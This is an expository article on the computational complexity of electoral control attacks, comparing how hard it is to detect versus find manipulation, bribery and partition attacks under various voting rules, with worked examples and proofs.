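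If x=1 is missing, the formula candidate can still get through a first round with x=0 and y=1, but it then faces only y=0 in the final and loses. As in E6, the answer for an incomplete set is no, and the question of restricted solutions doesn't arise. The one exception is an input with only the formula candidate and a single assignment. If that assignment or its complement satisfies F, which is quick to check, the chair can succeed by giving everyone a bye.

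Assignment candidates are easy to elect. The chair puts the formula candidate alone in the first round, where it loses, and all the others win the final together. The preprint suggests putting everyone in the first round instead. That fails if the assignment candidates encode a solution, because the formula candidate then wins alone, but the argument holds with the first partition. If the candidates include anyone outside the set for F, everyone wins if the chair gives them all a bye.

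### A bye when ties eliminate

E4 doesn't work when tied candidates are eliminated. If two or more assignment candidates were the only candidates in a first round, they would all win and so be eliminated. The chair could therefore discard them at will, and the decision problem could again become whether a solution exists in a restricted family.

E5 solves this with three special candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose names are always 0, 01 and 10. The formula appears only in the names of the assignment candidates. Nobody except *a*, *b* and *c* can ever win:

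| Special candidates present | Other candidates | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| *b* and *c*, with or without *a* | anyone or nobody | *b* and *c* |
| *a* and one of *b* and *c* | exactly one value for each variable of a formula in B, spelling a solution | *a* |
| *a* and one of *b* and *c* | exactly one value for each variable of a formula in B, not spelling a solution | *a* and the other special candidate |
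| *a* and one of *b* and *c* | any other set | nobody |
| only *b* or only *c* | at least one | that special candidate |
| only *b* or only *c* | nobody | nobody |
| only *a*, or none of the three | anyone or nobody | nobody |

Suppose all three special candidates are running with the complete set of assignment candidates for F, and the chair wants *a* to win. *a* loses if *b* and *c* are both in the final, where they win, or if neither is. The chair therefore has to remove exactly one of *b* and *c*, and also reduce the assignment candidates to one per variable.

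The chair could try to do these jobs separately, but there is only one first round:

- If *b* is alone in it, *b* drops out, but all 2*d* assignment candidates are still in the final and nobody wins.
- If *b* is there with some assignment candidates but without *a* or *c*, *b* wins and advances.
- If only assignment candidates are there, they drop out, but *b* and *c* are both in the final.

To remove *b* and half of the assignment candidates together, the chair has to send *a* into the first round with them. Under ties eliminate, *a* advances only if it wins alone, which requires a solution of F. For "x and not y", the first round consists of *a*, *b*, x=1 and y=0, and *a* wins alone. The final consists of *a*, *c*, x=0 and y=1. Those values don't satisfy the formula, so *a* and *c* tie, and a tied win is enough for the chair. Exchanging *b* and *c* also works, but the other 126 of the 128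 partitions fail.

E5 relies on ties being treated differently in the two rounds. A tie between *a* and another special candidate eliminates *a* in the first round but counts as a success in the final. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider this combination of standards unreasonable. They would pair ties promote with the goal of being a winner, and ties eliminate with the goal of being the only winner, but they include the mixed cases because researchers customarily study both tie rules. Of the four systems, only E5 has a gap that depends on this combination of standards.

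The remaining inputs are all easy to decide. A chair who favors *b* needs at least one other candidate besides *a*. If *a* is running, the chair puts it alone in the first round, where it drops out, and *b* wins the final with or without *c*. The same goes for *c*.

If the favorite is *a* and only one of the other two special candidates is running, say *b*, the chair needs one value for each variable of some formula in B. The candidates representing those values get a bye along with *a* and *b*, and any others go into the first round and drop out. (The preprint's wording gives the bye to the wrong candidates.) The assignment doesn't have to be a solution, because *a* at least ties for the win whether or not it is one. Missing candidates therefore can't turn this case into a hard question about restricted solutions.

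When all three special candidates are present, two kinds of input besides the complete set allow *a* to win. If the other candidates spell exactly one assignment, the chair puts *b* alone in the first round, and *a* then beats *c* in the final, outright or in a tie. If they spell one assignment for a formula F and one for a different formula G, *a* can win when at least one assignment satisfies its formula. The chair puts the candidates spelling that assignment in the first round with *a* and *b*, and gives those spelling the other a bye with *c*. Both kinds of input supply the assignments, so the algorithm only has to read them and, in the second case, check them.

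### Twelve attack types with a possible gap

With E1 and E2, these constructions cover twelve attack types. If a Borodin-Demers set exists, each of the twelve has an election system with an easy winner problem, an easy decision problem and a hard search problem:

| System | Attack types | Number of types | Where the solution appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | constructive manipulation and constructive bribery | 2 | order of candidates on a ballot |
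| E2 | destructive manipulation and destructive bribery | 2 | order of candidates on a ballot |
| E3 | constructive and destructive partition of voters, under both tie rules | 4 | first choices in a group of voters |
| E4 | constructive partition of candidates, ties promote | 1 | names in the first-round group |
| E5 | constructive partition of candidates, ties eliminate | 1 | names in the first-round group |
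| E6 | constructive run-off partition of candidates, under both tie rules | 2 | names in the group with F0 |

In all the partition systems, success in a complete election requires a solution to the formula, and the answer to the decision problem is yes because every formula in B has one. If the input contains a particular assignment, the algorithm can check it. For every other input, the rule makes the answer depend on which candidates and voters are present, not on which solutions the formula has. A rule under which the chair could succeed by assembling any solution would be simpler, but its decision problem could be as hard as the question the formula encodes.

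The recipe doesn't produce one system for all twelve attacks. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe the proofs as "enormously differing", since each has to fit how a particular attack changes the election. The list excludes destructive partition of candidates, with or without a run-off, because search reduces to decision for those attacks under every election system.

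## Attacks that can always be found once they can be detected

For fourteen other attack types, no election system can have an easy decision problem and a hard search problem. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove this for adding or deleting voters or candidates, and for destructive partition of candidates with or without a run-off. For each type they reduce search to decision, giving a polynomial-time procedure that finds a successful attack by asking an oracle yes-or-no questions about attacks of the same type.

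These proofs need no unproved assumption. They also cover every election system, including systems whose winners are hard to compute.

### Adding voters one at a time

In control by adding voters, the chair has a pool of unregistered voters whose preferences are known, and may register up to a given number of them. The procedure for making a favorite win has four steps:

1. Ask whether the chair can succeed at all. If not, report that and stop.
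2. Take any voter from the pool. Ask whether the chair could still succeed with this voter added and the limit lowered by one.
3. If the answer is yes, add the voter and lower the limit. If it is no, discard the voter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pool is empty or the limit is zero. The added voters are the attack.

The procedure never discards a needed voter. By step 2, it has established that some successful choice of voters exists. If no such choice includes the voter in question, there must be one that leaves this voter out.

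In a five-voter plurality election, Ann and Ben have two first places each and Cleo has one. The chair wants Cleo to win and may add two voters from a pool of four. In that pool, voter 1 would vote for Ben, voter 2 for Cleo, voter 3 for Ann and voter 4 for Cleo.

| Question | First places for Ann, Ben, Cleo | Additions left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chair succeed at all? | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | yes |
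| With voter 1 added? | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | no |
| With voter 2 added? | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | yes |
| With voter 3 added? | 3, 2, 2 | 0 | no |
| With voter 4 added? | 2, 2, 3 | 0 | yes |

After five questions, the chair adds voters 2 and 4, and Cleo wins with three votes. A pool of 1,000 voters would take at most 1,001 questions, although it has 2^1000 subsets.

Adding voter 2 alone would have made Cleo a tied winner. The procedure keeps the attack within the limit but doesn't minimize it. A chair who wants the smallest attack can first ask whether zero additions are enough (no) and then whether one is (yes). With a limit of one, the procedure then discards voter 1, adds voter 2 and stops, after four questions in all.

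The chair never has to count the votes. When the procedure ends, the chair can make no further changes but can still succeed, so Cleo must already be winning. More generally, asking the oracle about an election with a limit of zero is the same as asking whether Cleo is a winner.

*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) lists adding and deleting voters under plurality as problems in P, so the chair can answer every question in the procedure with a polynomial-time algorithm instead of an oracle.

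The other adding and deleting cases differ only in what the chair adds or deletes. Destructive control uses an oracle for the destructive version of the problem. The oldest form of adding candidates, from 1992, doesn't limit how many the chair can add, so its procedure has to go through the whole pool.

Asking about voters individually would be too slow if the input listed each different ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it. A million identical voters would take up one short line of input but require a million questions. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use binary search instead. The chair asks whether success is possible with at least half a million of these voters added, raises or lowers that number after each answer, and finds how many to add in about twenty questions.

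### When the winners are hard to compute

Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018) study three systems of this kind in *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*. One is Lewis Carroll's system, also called Dodgson's system after his real name. The Kemeny rule picks a ranking that disagrees with the voters on as few pairs of candidates as possible and elects its top candidate. Young's rule elects whoever needs the fewest voters removed to beat or tie every rival head to head.

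For all three systems, the winner problem is probably not even in NP, and control is harder still. Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that three control problems are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: adding candidates under the Kemeny rule, adding voters under Young's rule, and deleting voters under Young's rule. They conjecture the same for every standard type of control under all three systems.

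The procedure for adding candidates works for the Kemeny rule as well as for plurality. With an oracle for the decision problem, a chair could find which candidates to add in polynomial time, because the oracle also determines the winners. Nobody has such an oracle in practice, so the attack is hard to find, and detecting it is equally hard.

### Stopping a candidate by partition

Destructive partition of candidates doesn't seem to suit this approach, because an ordinary partition problem has no way to specify that one candidate's place is already fixed. If the chair puts Ann in the first round, for example, the oracle can't answer questions about where to put the rest.

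Under the ties-promote rule, the chair can stop Cleo from winning exactly when she fails to win an election held among some subset of the candidates that includes her.

If there is such a subset, the chair has its members compete in a first round and puts everyone else in the other group. Cleo drops out immediately, so what happens afterwards doesn't matter.

Conversely, suppose some partition stops Cleo. If she lost in the first round, the group she was in is a subset that doesn't elect her. If she lost in the final, the finalists are such a subset. So if the chair can stop Cleo at all, the chair can do it in the first round.

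This argument first appeared in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008), in a proof about one family of voting rules. Hemaspaandra and colleagues noticed that it holds for every election system and used it to reduce search to decision.

The chair's task is now to find the right subset, which is much like deleting candidates. The procedure starts with all the candidates and tries to remove each one except Cleo:

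1. Ask whether the chair can stop Cleo. If not, report that and stop.
2. Choose a rival and ask whether the chair could still stop Cleo if this rival were not running.
3. If the answer is yes, remove the rival. If it is no, keep the rival.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other rivals. Then put Cleo and the rivals who are left in a first round, and everyone else in the other group.

We can run this on the seven-voter plurality election in which Cleo has three first places, Ann and Ben have two each and Dora has none:

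| Candidates in the question | Can the chair stop Cleo? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dora | yes | continue |
| Ben, Cleo, Dora | yes | remove Ann |
| Cleo, Dora | yes | remove Ben |
| Cleo | no | keep Dora |

The chair puts Cleo and Dora in the first round. The four voters who prefer other candidates to Cleo all rank Dora above her, so Dora wins four to three. Putting Cleo in a first round with Ann would also have worked.

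If the other group has a bye, Cleo and Dora must hold the first round. If Cleo and Dora had the bye instead, Cleo would win a final against Ann and Dora.

### How the procedure does without a winner test

If the winner problem were easy, the chair could hold a trial count after each removal and stop as soon as Cleo lost. The chair can't do this when the winner problem is hard, and can't get a winner test by setting a limit to zero either, because partition has no limit. The oracle reveals only whether *some* subset makes Cleo lose, not whether the current candidates do.

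The last two answers in the example settle this. Since the answer for Cleo and Dora was yes, Cleo must lose either when she runs against Dora or when she runs alone. Since the answer for Cleo alone was no, she doesn't lose when she runs alone. So she must lose when she runs against Dora, and we can conclude this without looking at any ballots.

The same reasoning works for any number of candidates. The chair ends with a *minimal* set, meaning that removing any one rival would make Cleo impossible to stop. Cleo loses either in the whole set or in some smaller part of it. If Cleo lost in a smaller part, that part would leave out at least one rival, and the chair could still stop Cleo after removing that rival, which contradicts the answer "no". So Cleo loses in the whole set.

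The chair needs to test each rival only once. If Cleo can't lose without Dora in the race, removing Ann or Ben later won't change that, because each removal leaves fewer subsets to choose from. An election with a hundred candidates therefore takes at most a hundred questions.

A minimal set need not be the smallest possible. In another election, removing candidates in one order might leave a set of two and removing them in a different order might leave a set of five, and either set would be a correct solution.

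### When ties eliminate

If ties eliminate, the chair only has to keep Cleo from being the *sole* winner of her group. The chair can stop her exactly when some subset of candidates that includes her has no winner, several winners, or one winner other than her.

If there is such a subset, putting its members in the first round eliminates Cleo. Conversely, if a partition stops her, she either is eliminated in the first round, so she wasn't the sole winner there, or loses the final, so she wasn't the sole winner among the finalists.

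The procedure makes the same queries as before, but to an oracle for the ties-eliminate version. It ends with a minimal set in which the target is not the sole winner.

Whether the attack is possible can depend on the tie rule. In the five-voter election, Ann ties with Ben when all three candidates run. She beats Ben three votes to two if Cleo is absent, and beats Cleo four to one if Ben is absent. Under ties promote, the chair can't stop Ann, because she is at least a tied winner in every subset. Under ties eliminate, the chair can put all three candidates in the first round. Ann and Ben then tie and drop out along with Cleo, leaving nobody for the final.

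The procedure finds this partition in three questions. The chair can stop Ann from winning when all three candidates are running, but not if either Ben or Cleo is missing, so the procedure keeps both.

### Easy together or hard together

A reduction from search to decision doesn't make either problem easy. For destructive partition of candidates, for example, both problems are easy under one familiar voting rule and hard under another.

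In the version of the Copeland rule used in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, a candidate gets one point for each head-to-head win and a fixed amount between zero and one for each tie. Suppose that five candidates have two wins each:

- Ann beats Ben and Ed
- Ben beats Cleo and Ed
- Cleo beats Ann and Dora
- Dora beats Ann and Ben
- Ed beats Cleo and Dora

To stop Cleo, the chair looks for a rival who can overtake her in some subset of the candidates. Suppose the chair tries Ann. Ben and Ed help Ann relative to Cleo, because they lose to Ann and beat Cleo. Dora hurts Ann, because she beats Ann and loses to Cleo. Without Dora, Ann still has two wins but Cleo has only one. The chair therefore puts everyone except Dora in the first round, and Cleo is eliminated.

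This greedy method works because the result between two candidates doesn't depend on who else is running. Trying each rival in turn solves both the decision and search problems in polynomial time. The corresponding constructive attacks are NP-hard under the same rule.

Under plurality, candidates can't be judged separately, because when one drops out, that candidate's votes pass to the voters' next remaining choices, which depend on who else has dropped out. Carleton and colleagues prove that destructive partition of candidates under plurality is NP-complete when ties promote. The reduction still holds, but here it means that detecting the attack is as hard as finding it.

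Adding candidates is another hard case under plurality. Bui and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the minimum number of candidates the chair needs to add.

### The full classification

The table combines these results, marked "always", with those of the constructions based on a Borodin-Demers set, marked "gap possible".

| Attack | Constructive | Destructive |
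|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | always | always |
| Deleting voters | always | always |
| Adding candidates, with a limit | always | always |
| Adding candidates, without a limit | always | always |
| Deleting candidates | always | always |
| Partition of candidates (two tie rules) | gap possible | always |
| Run-off partition of candidates (two tie rules) | gap possible | always |
| Partition of voters (two tie rules) | gap possible | gap possible |
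| Manipulation | gap possible | gap possible |
| Bribery | gap possible | gap possible |

Counting each tie rule separately, search always reduces to decision for fourteen types of attack, and a gap between the two is possible for twelve. For historical reasons, Hemaspaandra and colleagues include adding candidates without a limit. Later work mostly uses the version with a limit, which matches the other adding and deleting problems.

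### Why the attacks differ

The types marked "always" resemble SAT, where fixing one variable leaves a smaller formula. The chair can settle one small choice, leaving a smaller case of the same attack. Adding a voter leaves an ordinary election with one more registered voter, a shorter pool and a lower limit, while discarding a voter only shortens the pool. The chair has only these two options to compare and can query the oracle about both.

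With manipulation and bribery, there are too many possible ballots to try one by one. With partition, each voter or candidate goes into one of only two groups, but fixing one assignment doesn't leave another partition problem.

Destructive partition of candidates avoids this difficulty because only one group matters. Suppose the chair has a partition that eliminates Cleo in the first round. If a new candidate enters the race, the chair can put them in the group without Cleo, and Cleo still loses. An attack on part of the field therefore extends to the whole field, so the chair can safely set candidates aside while looking for the right subset.

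In the constructive case, the chair can't ignore any candidate. Cleo has to win the final, so every other candidate must lose either in a first round or to her in the final. A newcomer might win the other group and defeat her in the final, or change the result of her own group.

In E6, the system for run-off partition, the oracle's answers can give the chair no information about which group a candidate should join. For the formula "x and not y", the chair needs to know whether the candidate for x = 1 belongs with F0 or F1, but the oracle answers yes for the full set of six candidates and no if any of them is missing, whichever assignment solves the formula.

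Deleting candidates is different even when the aim is constructive, because a deleted candidate is gone and can't affect the result.

With partition of voters, there can be a gap between detecting an attack and finding one even when the aim is destructive. Every candidate runs in both first-round elections, so Cleo may lose in one group of voters but still advance from the other and win the final. Under E3, the chair can stop Dora only if Ann wins both groups, so the chair has to place every voter correctly.

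## Attack types that are one decision problem, and whether their searches are equally hard

The subset test from the last section is the same whether the chair tries to stop Cleo by partition of candidates or by run-off partition. Since both attacks succeed on exactly the same inputs, they are one decision problem, and researchers call them a *collapsing pair*.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues seem to have been the first to notice this, in 2012. The 2008 paper on Llull and Copeland voting contained the test for both attacks but treated them as different problems. Other papers also treated them as different, and those that classified both attacks under the same voting rule proved one result twice.

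### Seven pairs among 44 types

The 44 standard types of control include two versions of every destructive attack. The chair may want to stop Cleo from winning at all, or only to stop her from winning alone. With both aims included, the following types coincide under every election system:

- If ties promote and the aim is to stop Cleo from winning at all, partition of candidates coincides with run-off partition. This is one pair.
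- If ties eliminate, partition and run-off partition coincide with each other and across both aims. These four types form six pairs.

The 2012 preprint counts only two equalities, one for each tie rule, because it considers only the first aim.

The two aims coincide under the ties-eliminate rule because the chair can turn a tie into a defeat. If a partition leaves Cleo tied with Ann in the final, the chair can instead put all of that partition's finalists into one first-round group. Cleo and Ann tie there too, so both are eliminated.

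When ties promote, a tied candidate survives the first round, so this trick fails. If the chair only wants to stop a candidate from winning alone, partition and run-off partition can then give different answers. In the five-voter plurality election from the beginning, for example, Ann ties with Ben when all three candidates run, but she beats either rival head to head, and Ben beats Cleo.

To stop Ann from winning alone by partition of candidates, the chair can leave the first round empty and give everyone a bye. All three candidates meet in the final, where Ann and Ben tie. With a run-off, the chair has four possible splits:

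| One group | Other group | Finalists | Result of the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cleo | nobody | Ann, Ben | Ann wins 3–2 |
| Ann, Ben | Cleo | Ann, Cleo | Ann wins 4–1 |
| Ann, Cleo | Ben | Ann, Ben | Ann wins 3–2 |
| Ann | Ben, Cleo | Ann, Ben | Ann wins 3–2 |

Ann ties only when all three candidates are running, and every run-off removes somebody before the final.

### No other pair coincides under every system

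Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, checked whether any other pairs coincide. The 44 types form 946 pairs, but 624 of these can't be compared because their inputs differ. For example, adding voters requires a pool of unregistered voters, which partition doesn't use. Of the 322 comparable pairs, only the seven already known coincide under every election system.

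Two attack types do not always coincide if there is an election in which one succeeds and the other fails. There is such a plurality election for each of the other 315 pairs. One of these elections has two candidates, Ann and Ben, and a single voter, who prefers Ann. Ann is the only winner however the chair partitions this election, so every constructive partition attack in her favor succeeds and every destructive one against her fails, which separates 144 of the pairs.

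Other pairs needed much larger examples, with up to 18 votes and seven candidates. Carleton and colleagues built some by hand and found others with programs that tried random elections until one worked. No run took more than 21 seconds of processor time. A different person then wrote separate programs to check every example, and a human also checked the ones found by computer.

These separations don't depend on any unproved assumption, because an election where one attack succeeds and the other fails proves that their decision problems differ. If we knew only that one problem is in P and the other is NP-complete, we would have to assume P ≠ NP to conclude that they differ.

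In 38 of the 315 pairs, one attack succeeds whenever the other does, but not the other way round. For instance, if the chair can use a run-off partition to stop Ann from winning alone when ties promote, the chair can also do it when ties eliminate. The converse fails in the five-voter election, where no run-off partition stops Ann when ties promote, but putting all three candidates in one group stops her when ties eliminate.

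### Extra pairs under particular rules

Two attack types that differ in general can still coincide under a particular voting rule. For example, under a rule where nobody ever wins, all comparable constructive attacks coincide because none of them can succeed.

Carleton and colleagues found no extra pairs for plurality and one for veto. The veto pair arises when the chair partitions the voters and tied candidates are eliminated. Here the chair can stop Cleo from winning alone exactly when the chair can stop her from winning at all. With three or more candidates, the chair can always do both. With two, the only difficult case is a tie in the final. The chair can then put all the voters in one group. The two candidates tie in that group and in the other, which has no voters, so both are eliminated.

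Approval voting has 14 extra pairs, mostly because a candidate's number of approvals doesn't depend on who else is running. The chair can stop Cleo from winning alone by partitioning the candidates exactly when some other candidate has at least as many approvals as she does. Two more destructive types therefore join the group of four, which adds nine pairs. The other five are the pair found for veto and four pairs that match constructive partition of candidates with its run-off version, one for each combination of tie rule and aim.

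These results complicate comparisons between voting rules, which researchers often make by counting how many standard attacks each rule resists. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014) already described the usual list as having 22 types, "or 21" because of a collapse. A rule that resists four versions of one decision problem could be credited once or four times. Carleton and colleagues argue that these may fairly count as four strengths, because the four attacks work by different mechanisms. Merging the entries would also give different rules scorecards of different lengths. They think knowing which attacks a rule resists matters more than knowing how many, since election organizers can then choose a rule that resists the attacks they expect.

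### Seven more rules

In 2026, Chavrimootoo and colleagues extended the comparison to seven more voting rules and found 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations. They also proved that no constructive type coincides with a destructive type under any voting rule. In an election with one candidate and one voter, a chair who has nothing to add and no right to delete can't change the result, even by a partition. If the candidate wins, only the constructive attack succeeds; otherwise, only the destructive one does, so the two types differ.

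Most of the new collapses, 55 of the 64, come from *ranked pairs*. This rule accepts head-to-head victories in order of their margins, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. It never elects more than one candidate, so it makes no difference whether ties promote or eliminate, or whether the aim concerns winning or winning alone. That is enough to account for all the collapses under this rule:

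- Each of the five ways of adding or deleting has a constructive and a destructive pair, which makes 10.
- Each of the three kinds of constructive partition has four versions that coincide, which makes 18.
- Destructive partition of voters has four versions that coincide, which makes 6.
- Destructive partition of candidates, with and without a run-off, has eight versions that coincide, which makes 28.

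The total is 62, the seven universal pairs and 55 others.

The other nine new collapses come from the Schulze rule, which compares chains of head-to-head victories. Copeland and Llull voting, which differ in how many points they give for a head-to-head tie, also have nine extra pairs each, but these follow from the 2008 paper. The remaining three rules have no extra pairs. For nine pairs that separate under Copeland, Llull or Schulze, it is still open whether one attack succeeds whenever the other does.

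### Equal decisions with unequal searches

Two collapsing types have the same decision problem, but a solution for one may not work for the other. For example, a partition that stops Cleo when one group has a bye may not stop her when both groups hold a first round. It is therefore not obvious that the two searches are equally hard.

Two searches could differ in difficulty even when they share a decision problem. Carleton and colleagues illustrate this with the trivial decision problem that accepts every string *q*, for which they define two kinds of proof. The first is always empty, so finding it is trivial. The second must answer a question about *q* that is in NP ∩ coNP but not in P, so it can't always be found in polynomial time.

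We can turn a proof that answers *q* into an empty proof by discarding its contents, but turning an empty proof into one that answers *q* would mean answering *q* from scratch. If P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, solutions for a collapsing pair of control types could in principle also be easy to convert in only one direction.

### Converting one partition into another

Carleton and colleagues prove that the two searches are equally hard, up to polynomial time, for every collapsing pair in the 2022 classification, including the pairs that collapse only under veto or approval voting. A polynomial-time procedure turns a successful partition for one type into a successful partition of the same election for the other. If the winners are hard to compute, the procedure may need an oracle for the winner problem.

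The seven-voter plurality election from the beginning shows how this works. Cleo wins when all four candidates run, but loses four to three to each rival head to head. Suppose we have a run-off partition that stops her and want one that works when one group has a bye. We could try keeping the same groups and giving one of them the bye, but the right choice depends on the partition:

| Run-off partition | Where Cleo loses | If Cleo's group holds the first round | If the other group holds it |
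|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Cleo / Ben, Dora | first round, to Ann | Cleo is stopped | Cleo wins |
| Cleo / Ann, Ben, Dora | final, to Ann | Cleo wins | Cleo is stopped |

In the second row, Cleo advances unopposed if her group holds the first round. The other three have a bye to the final, where she beats them with three first places.

In general, the chair finds the contest that Cleo lost and makes its participants the first-round group. In both rows, that contest was between Ann and Cleo, so the chair puts those two in the first round and gives Ben and Dora the bye. Ann then eliminates Cleo. Finding the contest requires counting at most three elections, the two first rounds and the final, so the procedure needs access to the winner problem.

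The reverse conversion is similar. If Cleo lost in the first round of a partition with a bye, she also loses in a run-off with the same groups. If she lost in the final, the finalists form one group and everyone else forms the other.

Some conversions don't require counting any votes. Under certain rules, a sole winner always remains the sole winner when other candidates drop out. Suppose the chair wants to stop Cleo from winning alone and has a partition with a bye that does this under one of the two tie rules. Cleo can't have been the sole winner of the original election, or no partition would have stopped her. The chair can therefore leave the first round empty, and under either tie rule the final will repeat the original election, which Cleo doesn't win alone. Carleton and colleagues point out that this works even if the winners are hard to compute.

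The new collapses under ranked pairs also hold for search. If a rule never elects more than one candidate, neither the tie rule nor the choice between winning and winning alone affects which actions succeed. The only other difference within a collapsing pair is whether one group has a bye, and the method of finding the contest that Cleo lost handles that. The 2022 proofs don't cover the nine extra pairs under Copeland, Llull and Schulze.

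### Which searches are easy

A conversion shows that two searches are about equally hard, but not whether they are easy. Carleton and colleagues determined whether the searches are easy or hard for every collapsing group under plurality, veto and approval. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard, and a dash means that the types don't coincide under that rule.

| Types that coincide | Plurality | Veto | Approval |
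|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a candidate from winning by partition or run-off partition of candidates, ties promote | hard | hard | polynomial time |
| The same attacks with ties eliminate, for either aim | hard | hard | polynomial time |
| Stopping a candidate from winning alone by partition or run-off partition of candidates, ties promote | – | – | polynomial time |
| Destructive partition of voters, ties eliminate, for either aim | – | polynomial time | polynomial time |
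| Constructive partition and run-off partition of candidates, for each tie rule and aim | – | – | polynomial time |

Most of the hard entries follow from earlier NP-completeness proofs, because an NP-complete decision problem has an NP-hard search. But for plurality with ties promote, *Anyone but Him* had covered only attacks that aim to stop a candidate from winning alone. Carleton and colleagues used the same election with a modified argument to prove that the decision problem is also NP-complete when the aim is to stop the candidate from winning at all.

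The proof starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether one can choose at most *k* elements so that every set on a given list contains at least one of them. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and *k* = 1. The only solution is to choose 2. The election has one candidate for each element, the target Cleo, and a rival, Dora. The 43 voters are:

- 16 who rank Cleo first and Dora second
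- 13 who rank Dora first and Cleo second
- 4 who rank candidates 1 and 2 at the top, followed by Cleo
- 4 who rank candidates 2 and 3 at the top, followed by Cleo
- 2 for each element, who rank that element's candidate first and Dora second

The chair needs a first-round group in which Cleo loses. If Dora is not in it, Cleo inherits her 13 votes and wins easily. If Dora is in it, the result depends on which element candidates join them:

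| Element candidates in the group | Votes for Cleo | Votes for Dora |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 |
| any two | 16 | 15 |
| all three | 16 | 13 |

Each set without a chosen element gives Cleo four extra votes, and each chosen element takes two votes from Dora. No element candidate gets more than ten votes. Dora wins only when candidate 2 is the only other candidate running against her and Cleo, so the chair has to solve the hitting set problem to stop Cleo.

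The general construction works the same way. Cleo's total is always even and Dora's is always odd, so the two never tie. In every group, Cleo either wins alone or loses, so the same election works for both aims.

Under approval voting, the chair only has to count the approvals to find a successful partition of candidates or see that there is none. Suppose Ann and Ben have five approvals each, Cleo has three, and the chair wants Cleo to win a run-off partition in which ties eliminate. The chair puts Cleo in one group and everyone else in the other. Ann and Ben tie for first there and drop out, leaving Cleo as the only finalist. The same split works whenever at least two candidates share the highest number of approvals. If only one candidate has the highest number and it isn't Cleo, no partition can make her win, because that candidate wins every round.

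## How secure is the assumption behind the hardness results?

The systems E1 to E6 separate search from decision only if a Borodin-Demers set exists, and nobody has proved that one does. Hemaspaandra and colleagues derive its existence from P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, and they point to the hardness of factoring as a reason to accept that assumption. Together with P ≠ NP, these statements form a chain in which each implies the next:

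1. No polynomial-time algorithm factors whole numbers.
2. P ≠ NP ∩ coNP.
3. The Borodin-Demers condition holds, meaning that a Borodin-Demers set exists.
4. P ≠ NP.

If P = NP, then SAT is in P, and the variable-by-variable procedure finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, so no Borodin-Demers set can exist.

The hardness results for these elections require only the third statement. A fast factoring algorithm would refute the first statement and leave the other three open. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish the third, because as far as anyone knows, SAT could be hard even if every easily recognized set of satisfiable formulas is easy to solve.

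### Twelve separations that stand or fall together

The constructions show that the Borodin-Demers condition implies a gap between search and decision for each of the twelve attack types. Conversely, if any one of the twelve has a gap under any election system with an easy winner problem, the Borodin-Demers condition holds.

To prove this for manipulation, suppose that under some voting system the winner problem and the decision problem are in P, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds successful votes whenever they exist. Let *x* be an input consisting of the candidates, the fixed votes, the strategic voters and their favorite.

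1. Write a program that checks a proposed set of strategic votes by counting the election. It is fast because the winner problem is easy.
2. Use the standard translation to turn this program and *x* into a formula S(*x*). Each of its solutions contains successful votes and a record of the count. As in the proof of the Borodin-Demers theorem, choose a translation that lets a decoder recover *x* from the formula.
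3. Let B contain S(*x*) for every input *x* on which manipulation can succeed.

To check whether a formula is in B, we recover *x* from it, rebuild S(*x*), compare the two formulas and run the decision algorithm on *x*. Every formula in B is satisfiable, because successful votes exist. If a polynomial-time algorithm could find a satisfying assignment for every formula in B, we could find successful votes in polynomial time by building S(*x*) and reading the ballots off its satisfying assignment. We assumed that this is impossible, so B is a Borodin-Demers set.

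The same proof works for bribes and partitions, since they are also short and can be checked with a count. So the twelve separations either all hold or all fail. For example, if someone found a gap for destructive bribery under an unfamiliar system, we could turn it into a Borodin-Demers set and use that set in E3 to get a gap for partition of voters.

Because the Borodin-Demers condition implies P ≠ NP, proving any of the twelve separations without an assumption would also resolve the open question of whether P equals NP.

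### If P were equal to NP ∩ coNP

A proof that P = NP ∩ coNP would remove the usual reason for believing that Borodin-Demers sets exist, but it would not show that there are none, because nobody has proved the converse of the Borodin-Demers theorem.

Suppose that P = NP ∩ coNP and that we want to solve a formula F from B. We could try to find the value of its first variable, x, by asking whether F has a solution with x = 1. Any such solution is a short proof of a "yes" answer. A "no" answer may have no short proof, because we would have to show that *every* solution has x = 0. Finding one solution with x = 0 isn't enough, since the formula "x or y", for instance, has one but also has two solutions with x = 1. The question may therefore lie outside coNP, in which case the assumption doesn't help.

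The difficulty disappears if every formula in B has exactly one solution, because that solution then proves the value of each variable. Questions about single variables are therefore in NP ∩ coNP. If P = NP ∩ coNP, they are also in P, and we can read off the solution one variable at a time. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that the converse does hold for this version of the theorem, which replaces NP with UP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has exactly one valid proof. A Borodin-Demers set whose formulas each have a single solution exists exactly when P ≠ UP ∩ coUP.

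Factoring fits this stricter version. If we ask whether 91 has a prime factor below some number K, we can require the proof of either answer to be the complete list of its prime factors in ascending order, 7 and 13. Each number has only one such list. So if factoring is hard, we can build puzzle formulas that each have exactly one solution, provided we also force the variables in the unused half of the formula to be 0. An E1 voter would then have to write the one assignment that works.

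The main evidence about the converse of the original theorem comes from Impagliazzo and Naor (1988). They constructed an *oracle world*, an imaginary setting in which every algorithm may consult the same black box, where P = NP ∩ coNP but the Borodin-Demers condition still holds. Many standard proofs work no matter what the black box does. No proof of that kind can establish the converse, because it would also apply in this oracle world, where the converse is false.

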